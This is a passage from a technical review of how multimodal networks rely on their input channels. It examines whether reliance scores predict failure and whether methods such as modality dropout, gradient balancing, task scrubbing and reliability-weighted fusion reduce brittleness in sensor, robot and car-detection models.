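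A cue-conflict score will probably predict failure poorly because it measures which cue a network prefers when two cues conflict, whereas most new conditions weaken or remove a cue without adding a conflicting one. For example, ResNet50 has a reputation for texture bias, but in Burgert and colleagues' tests it lost far more accuracy from disrupted local shapes than from smoothed textures.

"Generalization" also covers changes that favour different networks. Line drawings contain almost no texture, so they favour a network that can use shape, while pictures of animals half hidden by leaves may favour one that can recognise fur. If the ranking of two networks reverses between these tests, no single number can match their order on both. A narrower forecast might still succeed, such as which networks will follow texture in new images where shape and texture conflict.

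### Using reliance to respond to faults

A reliance score could help a system respond to a fault even if it can't predict how much performance will be lost. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this with their wearable-sensor method, which uses reliance scores to decide whether to drop faulty streams or reduce their influence.

To see whether the reliance scores mattered, the researchers kept one trained model fixed, changed only its scores, and tested it on five kinds of simulated corruption. The table gives the average F1 (from 0 to 1) over the seven activity classes and includes two rules that use no reliance scores.

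| Rule | Wrist accelerometer corrupted | Wrist temperature corrupted | All wrist sensors corrupted | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reversed order | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Always turn down | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Always drop | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Reversing the order made results worse in every column, so the scores contain information about which sensors the model can do without. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the model and the faults stayed the same. But the scores were only slightly better than the simple rule of always turning down the faulty streams, which did as well in two columns and almost as well in the others. Random scores tied with them on the mixed set of 50 conditions. The researchers chose this model because its reliance was uneven,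 which makes the order more likely to matter.

In another experiment, Mohapatra and colleagues replaced one to three of the sensor streams with white noise during training. The final scores for those streams were between 0.00 and 0.01, as expected for inputs that carry no information. The scores were less stable when the architecture changed. Making the layer that reads the temperature sensor eight times as wide raised the sensor's average share of reliance from 9.8% to 14.6%, although F1 changed by less than a point.

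### From one fault to another

Gerigk and colleagues repeated the swap test with a coloured background in a second simulator and with coloured cups on a real robot. These experiments also show how far a result for one cue carries over to another. The table gives the shortcut rates of two models after ordinary training.

| Cue that matched the instruction in training | SmolVLA | SmolVLA-V1 |
|---|---|---|
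| Camera viewpoint, simulated | 0% | 45% |
| Background colour, simulated | 0% | 100% |
| Cup colour, real robot | 0% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and background, real robot | 27.5% | 100% |

SmolVLA had the lower rate every time, so the ranking carried over but the amounts did not. SmolVLA-VLM's average shortcut rate was 17% for the viewpoint but 100% for the background, so a developer who tested only the viewpoint could have thought the model fairly safe.

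How well measured reliance predicts failure also depends on the kind of fault. Blanking and shuffling the images both destroy all their useful information, and on A-OKVQA they lowered the multimodal model's accuracy by similar amounts, so either test would have predicted the other well. Partial damage can have a very different effect. The car detector MoME performed best of all without lidar but did much worse when interference corrupted the lidar's data.

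The effects of losing different channels may be more closely related. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* also removed the text from three cross-attention models, which then scored below models trained on images alone by 1.7 points on X-rays, 3.3 on memes and 4.3 on SNLI-VE. The three datasets had ranked in the same order when the images were removed. Perhaps some models come to depend on having both inputs, so that losing either one harms performance. This is only a suggestion, because the evidence comes from one model design and three datasets.

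### Which forecasts are justified

The safest prediction is for a channel that a model does not use at all, because if the output stays the same whatever the channel contains, no fault confined to that channel can change it. A small drop in accuracy when a channel is blanked is weaker evidence that faults there will be harmless. Model B in the three-model example loses no accuracy when one of its inputs goes blank, but it can still give wrong answers when that input contradicts the other. A tester should therefore vary the channel's content and record changes in the output as well as in accuracy.

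It is also reasonable to expect performance to drop when a model loses a channel that it uses and that has a lot of information the others lack. This expectation does not depend on the correlations, because the remaining channels cannot supply the missing information. Performance can still drop even if the other channels contain the same information, because the model may be unable to use it.

The results give some support for using reliance scores to rank similar models when the measurement closely resembles the expected fault. For example, a developer choosing between robot policies could use action margin to decide which to test first for a known shortcut. None of the results justifies converting a reliance score into an expected failure rate, or applying it to a different kind of fault without a new test.

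A better experiment would train perhaps 20 copies of one detector on the same data, changing only the random seed. The researchers would measure each copy's reliance without using the faults they want to forecast, publish a predicted ranking of the copies, and then apply those faults. They would compare the ranking with how far each copy scored below a model trained on the remaining sensors, and check whether the copies' scores without faults predicted this shortfall just as well. Because only the seed would differ, any correlation could not come from differences in dataset, design or length of training.

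## Whether spreading reliance reduces brittleness

If relying on one channel makes a model brittle, training it to rely on that channel less should change how it fails. This is a stronger test than comparing models that already differ in reliance, as long as researchers measure the model's reliance on each channel, its score on ordinary data, and its score under a perturbation, both before and after training. Few studies report all three. Training methods also tend to change more than reliance, so a model can become more robust for some other reason.

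### Modality dropout

*Modality dropout* blanks whole channels at random during training, so the network has to answer some examples without the channel it would otherwise depend on. The model with inputs 2z and z shows the effect. Write a for the strong input's contribution, 2w₁, and b for the weak input's, w₂, so that the prediction is (a + b)z. If training blanks each input on a share p of the examples, and never both at once, the average squared error is

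(1 − 2p)(1 − a − b)² + p(1 − a)² + p(1 − b)²

The three terms come from examples with both inputs, only the strong input and only the weak one. The formula treats a and b alike, and the error is smallest when they are equal:

a = b = (1 − p) / (2 − 3p)

At p = 0.15, both weights are 0.55. Losing either input leaves a prediction of 0.55z, whereas the two-layer model predicted only 0.007z when it lost the strong input after ordinary training. But with both inputs working, the model predicts 1.10z, which is 10% too high. No fixed weighted sum can be right both with two inputs and with either one alone. A network that estimates z from each input separately and averages the available estimates would be right in all these cases. Dropout encourages a network to learn the weak channel, but how much accuracy this sacrifices when both inputs work depends on the network's design.

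Kurosawa's vibration detectors were two copies of the same network that differed only in whether training included random blanking. Blanking made the network far more robust to losing sensors and did not worsen its performance on clean data.

Results for car detectors are harder to interpret. The camera–lidar detector in *MambaFusion* had a dropout rate of 0.15 in training. Its nuScenes detection score fell from 77.9 to about 68.5 without cameras (87.9% of the clean score) and to about 62.1 without lidar (79.7%). However, the researchers did not report results for a version without dropout or measure how dropout changed the detector's reliance on each sensor. The detector also uses earlier frames and estimates of each sensor's reliability, either of which could explain some of its robustness.

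Dropout can also undo the harm a channel does without making the policy rely on that channel much. Lu and colleagues randomly masked proprioception while training their robot policies. Average success on the eight simulated tasks rose from 62.8% to 73.3%, about the same as the 72.6% for vision alone. The exception was push-wall, where the policy trained with masking succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for vision alone. In that task, a wall hides the target from the camera, but the target never moves, so proprioception is a good guide to its location.

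### Gradient balancing

Gradient balancing changes how fast the network learns from a channel instead of hiding the channel. Wu and colleagues first train for one ordinary pass through the data, then keep comparing the two channels' learning speeds. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the method takes five rebalancing steps, which replace the signal that normally adjusts the neglected channel's branch on each example with a recent average. The branch then gets no help from the other channel on individual examples and has to reduce its error using its own input.

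They also tried a simpler version, inspired by modality dropout, that randomly chooses between ordinary and rebalancing steps. The table compares both versions with ordinary training. Imbalance is the size of the average difference between the two conditional utilization rates.

| Task | Training | Average imbalance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.3 | 45.3% |
| Digits | Random steps | Not reported | 74.1% |
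| Digits | Guided steps | Not reported | 91.0% |
| Objects | Ordinary | 0.1 | 90.1% |
| Objects | Random steps | 0.0 | 91.4% |
| Objects | Guided steps | 0.0 | 91.4% |
| Gestures | Ordinary | 0.4 | 79.8% |
| Gestures | Random steps | 0.1 | 79.9% |
| Gestures | Guided steps | 0.3 | 80.2% |

On gestures, the random version reduced the imbalance much more than the guided one, but neither changed accuracy by more than the variation between training runs, so more even reliance brought no clear benefit. Balancing doubled accuracy on the digits task, which is the only one with a built-in perturbation. Colour matches the digit in training but is a poor guide to it in testing. Wu and colleagues did not test any network with a channel removed, so their results do not show whether balancing helps when a sensor fails.

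Lu and colleagues' method, called GAP, slows learning from proprioception mainly when the robot changes from one movement to another. It divides each demonstration wherever the direction of motion, the rotation or the gripper opening changes. A small recurrent network then estimates the probability ρ that each moment belongs to a transition. During the first half of training, the published rule for the proprioceptive part of the policy is

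change in weights = λ(1 − ρ) × usual change

With λ = 0.3, this part learns at no more than 30% of its usual rate, and it stops learning when a transition is certain. The algorithm uses the average ρ of each batch of 128 examples, so the slowing may vary less between movements than the design suggests.

The table gives success rates for policies that use vision alone, both inputs with ordinary training, and both inputs with GAP. The four tasks with new object positions are assembly, bin-picking, stacking and threading.

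| Test | Vision alone | Both, ordinary | Both, GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks | 72.6% | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| Six real-robot tasks | 63.3% | 43.3% | 82.5% |
| Four simulated tasks, usual positions | 63.8% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Same four tasks, new positions | 58.0% | 42.8% | 69.0% |

The ordinary policy dropped 10.0 points when the objects were moved and the GAP policy dropped 4.8, so GAP made the policy more robust as well as better on familiar tasks. Two tests also indicate that the GAP policy made better use of vision. In the first, letting the combined policy take over from the vision-only policy during transitions now did little harm. In the second, Lu and colleagues froze the visual part of each combined policy and trained a new output network to act on its features alone. GAP raised success on assembly from 61% to 74%, and from 45% to 69% with the objects in new positions.

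This is some of the better evidence that reliance affects brittleness, because the use of vision, clean performance and robustness improved together, and training never included the new positions. The visual part still did worse on assembly than the policy trained on vision alone (82.6%), so some neglect remained. Lu and colleagues did not test the policies with the camera or proprioception removed.

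### Basis reallocation

Chaudhuri and colleagues designed basis reallocation to address the shared neurons that they blame for modality collapse. They add a small network after each modality's encoder and train a separate classifier to identify which modality the features came from. The encoders learn to predict the patient's outcome while making this classifier fail, which pushes the modalities towards a common representation. Another small network then expands the features to their original size, which is meant to give useful features their own directions, separate from the noise.

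Their evidence about reliance is indirect. With basis reallocation, the combined representation kept more independent directions when they gave the neglected modality extra weight, and it became more similar to that modality's own representation. They did not shuffle or blank each modality to measure how much the predictions depended on it.

They did test hospital predictions with some modalities hidden. The table compares MUSE, an existing model for incomplete patient records, with a version that uses the new encoders. The scores are AUCs, and the column for hidden modalities averages over hiding rates from 10% to 70%.

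| Prediction | Model | No extra modalities hidden | Modalities hidden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | MUSE | 0.920 | 0.824 | 0.097 |
| Death | With basis reallocation | 0.938 | 0.853 | 0.085 |
| Readmission | MUSE | 0.735 | 0.678 | 0.057 |
| Readmission | With basis reallocation | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.057 |

Basis reallocation improved every score, but it made the drop only slightly smaller for death and no smaller for readmission. Most of the improvement on incomplete records therefore seems to come from a better model overall. Even the smaller drop for death may not come from the change in training, because the new version also fills in a missing modality with features from the most similar one available. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two in these results.

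### Task scrubbing

*Task scrubbing*, which Gerigk and colleagues developed for vision-language-action models, uses a similar contest between networks. A classifier tries to identify the robot's task from the image features. The visual part of the policy receives the classifier's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the task harder to identify. The total loss is

L = L_action + w × L_task

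where L_action is the error in the robot's actions, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The image features keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task.

The table shows results before and after scrubbing for the simulated bowl tasks with the largest viewpoint difference. In swapped pairs, the camera viewpoint suggests a different task from the one in the instruction. MiniVLA is a smaller VLA that produces its actions directly from its language model.

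| Model | Success, normal pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% → 66% | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% → 44% | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% |
| π₀ | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |

Language share, which estimates how strongly the instruction influences the policy's internal activity, also rose sharply. A newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so the policies had retained the cue, although they had mostly stopped acting on it.

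Fewer shortcuts cannot explain SmolVLA's gain. It never took the shortcut before scrubbing, but its success on swapped pairs still rose from 10% to 73%. The viewpoint may have been disrupting SmolVLA's movements without leading it to the wrong bowl, or scrubbing may simply have trained a better policy.

Penalizing attention to the image also raised language share, but it helped the larger models much less. With this penalty, π₀ succeeded on only 3% of swapped pairs and π₀.₅ on none.

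The results are probably a little optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each model partly by its success on swapped pairs, using one training run. One of the three π₀.₅ runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. On a real robot, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success from 47.5% to 92.5% when cup colour and background both conflicted with the instruction, but this test used one trained copy per condition. None of the experiments removed the image or the instruction.

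### Geodesic editing

It is also possible to change reliance after training. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* edits one layer of a multimodal model to make it respond more like the same layer in a text-only model. The researchers choose the layer by how far it has rotated from its text-only counterpart and how strongly its features are associated with errors when the image is missing. They split its weights into the k strongest directions and a remainder R, then rotate only the input directions V:

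W = R + UΣVᵀ becomes W′ = R + UΣV(η)ᵀ

V(η) lies a fraction η of the way along the shortest path, or *geodesic*, to the text-only directions. The researchers used η = 0.75. In the earlier example of a layer rotated by 16 degrees, this edit would leave a 4-degree rotation and reduce the response to the image feature from 0.28 to 0.07.

The researchers compared the edit with joint training, a much simpler method that trains a new model on every example both with the image and with a blank in its place. The table gives the change in F1 on SNLI-VE, the dataset of pictures and sentences. The shortfall is how far the original model scored below a text-only model when its images were removed.

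| Model | Original shortfall | Edit, image missing | Edit, both inputs | Joint training, image missing | Joint training, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 15.50 | +8.06 | −0.11 | +13.57 | −0.94 |
| CLIP, averaged features | 2.37 | +1.43 | −0.97 | +2.16 | −1.40 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.87 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +4.41 | −0.53 |

Joint training removed 64% to 91% of the shortfall. The edit removed about half of it in the cross-attention model and almost none in BLIP-2, but it usually did less harm than joint training when both inputs were present. The researchers suggest that BLIP-2's dependence on the image is spread over more layers than a single edit can reach. They did not measure reliance separately from the missing-image score, so the experiment cannot show that changed reliance caused the improvement.

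The edit also requires a trained text-only model. In the cross-attention case, that model scored 81.85 on text alone, while the edited model scored 74.41. Anyone who can store both models would do better to switch to the text-only model when the image is missing.

### When reliance changes but robustness does not

Shape bias is the main counterexample. Training on stylized pictures, which keep an object's shape but change its texture, had made image classifiers more biased towards shape and more robust to corruption. But Mummadi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, increased shape bias without consistently improving robustness. This suggests that the earlier gains came from the greater variety of training pictures (data augmentation).

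Modality dropout and joint training both expose the network to blank channels during training, and most tests then use the same fault. The network may learn to detect a blank channel and adjust to it without relying any less on that channel when it works. This would still be useful, but it would not protect the network when a channel supplies wrong information.

GAP and the balancing method of Wu and colleagues are better tests of whether spreading reliance reduces brittleness, because neither trains the network on the test conditions. GAP improved performance with objects in new positions, and balancing improved accuracy with misleading colours. But both methods change the network's features as well as how it uses them, and better features alone could improve robustness.

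*Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) found that complex multimodal methods did not reliably beat a simple baseline on missing data. The cross-attention experiments in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* had similar results. They tested three published methods for missing inputs, SMIL, Flex-MoE and DyMo, on three datasets with the image removed. In seven of the nine comparisons, the method did worse than giving the original model a blank image. Most such methods assume that several channels remain, but in these tests only the text was left.

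### What balancing costs

The most direct drawback is a lower score on ordinary data. Joint training lowered F1 by 0.5 to 1.4 points in the three models. Task scrubbing had a much larger effect on π₀.₅, whose success on normal pairs fell from 97% to 57% in a second simulator, where the background colour was the misleading cue. SmolVLA lost only 3 points on the same task, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

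Too much balancing can also remove the benefit. When Lu and colleagues applied GAP for 90 of the 100 training passes instead of 50, success on assembly fell from 94% to 72%, slightly below the 75% for ordinary training. Success on assembly also depended on λ, with 91–96% for values from 0.2 to 0.4, but 77% at 0.1 and 70% at 0.8.

Balancing can give too much weight to a less useful channel. On Wu and colleagues' digits, balanced training raised the accuracy of the branch for grey images to 99.2%, as good as a network trained on grey images alone. But the full network scored only 91.0%, because it took a fixed average of this branch's output and that of the branch for coloured images, which provided little useful information.

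Relying on more channels also creates more ways to fail if all of them have to be right. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on 1% of trips, independently of the others. A system with one sensor then fails on 1% of trips, while a system that needs all ten of its sensors to be right fails on 9.6%. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this danger by attacking car detectors, where changing any one of three inputs was enough to defeat the standard model. A robot trained to follow its instruction more closely may likewise do worse when the instruction is wrong, but Gerigk and colleagues did not test this.

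### Balancing compared with judging reliability

An alternative is to let the weights change with the condition of the sensors. Suppose that two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, whose variances are normally 1 and 9. If the system gives weights v and 1 − v to the readings, the variance of its error is

v² × (variance of sensor 1) + (1 − v)² × (variance of sensor 2)

The best weights are proportional to 1 divided by each variance, normally 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the effect of a fault that raises the variance of sensor 1 to 100.

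| Weighting | Error variance, normal | Error variance, sensor 1 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 only | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 81.1 |
| Equal | 2.5 | 27.3 |
| Adjusted to current reliability | 0.9 | 8.3 |

Equal weights make the fault less harmful but nearly triple the error variance in normal operation. Adjusting the weights is better with or without the fault, as long as the system can accurately estimate each sensor's current reliability. If it fails to detect the fault, it keeps the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and its error variance is about three times that of equal weighting. Equal weighting therefore has an advantage when faults are hard to detect.

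*MambaFusion* uses a learned version of this adjustment. For each cell in its map of the ground, it combines camera features C and lidar features L as

fused features = [g × C/σ_C² + (1 − g) × L/σ_L²] / [g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²]

The network estimates the variances σ_C² and σ_L² from the features. It calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, from the features and from signs of reliability such as the density of laser points, the distance from the car and whether the camera views agree. When g is ½, the formula reduces to weighting each input by 1 divided by its variance, as in the example.

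The learned weights do not always compensate for a faulty sensor. When a fault narrowed the lidar's field of view, the detector's mAP fell from 74.9 to 46.0. With no lidar, its mAP was about 50.4, or 67.3% of the original. Switching off the faulty lidar would therefore have worked better than relying on the learned weights. The researchers did not test the detector under faults with the weighting removed, so how much the weighting contributes to robustness is unknown.

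Judging reliability also helps only if the network has learned to use the channel it switches to. In the *PROOF* experiments with walking robots, most of the improvement came from having the teacher practice without its terrain map, and the uncertainty estimate and gate added less. Training on faulty inputs can slightly lower the score when every sensor works. This happened with Mohan and colleagues' UP-Fuse, but the estimate of camera reliability more than made up for the loss.
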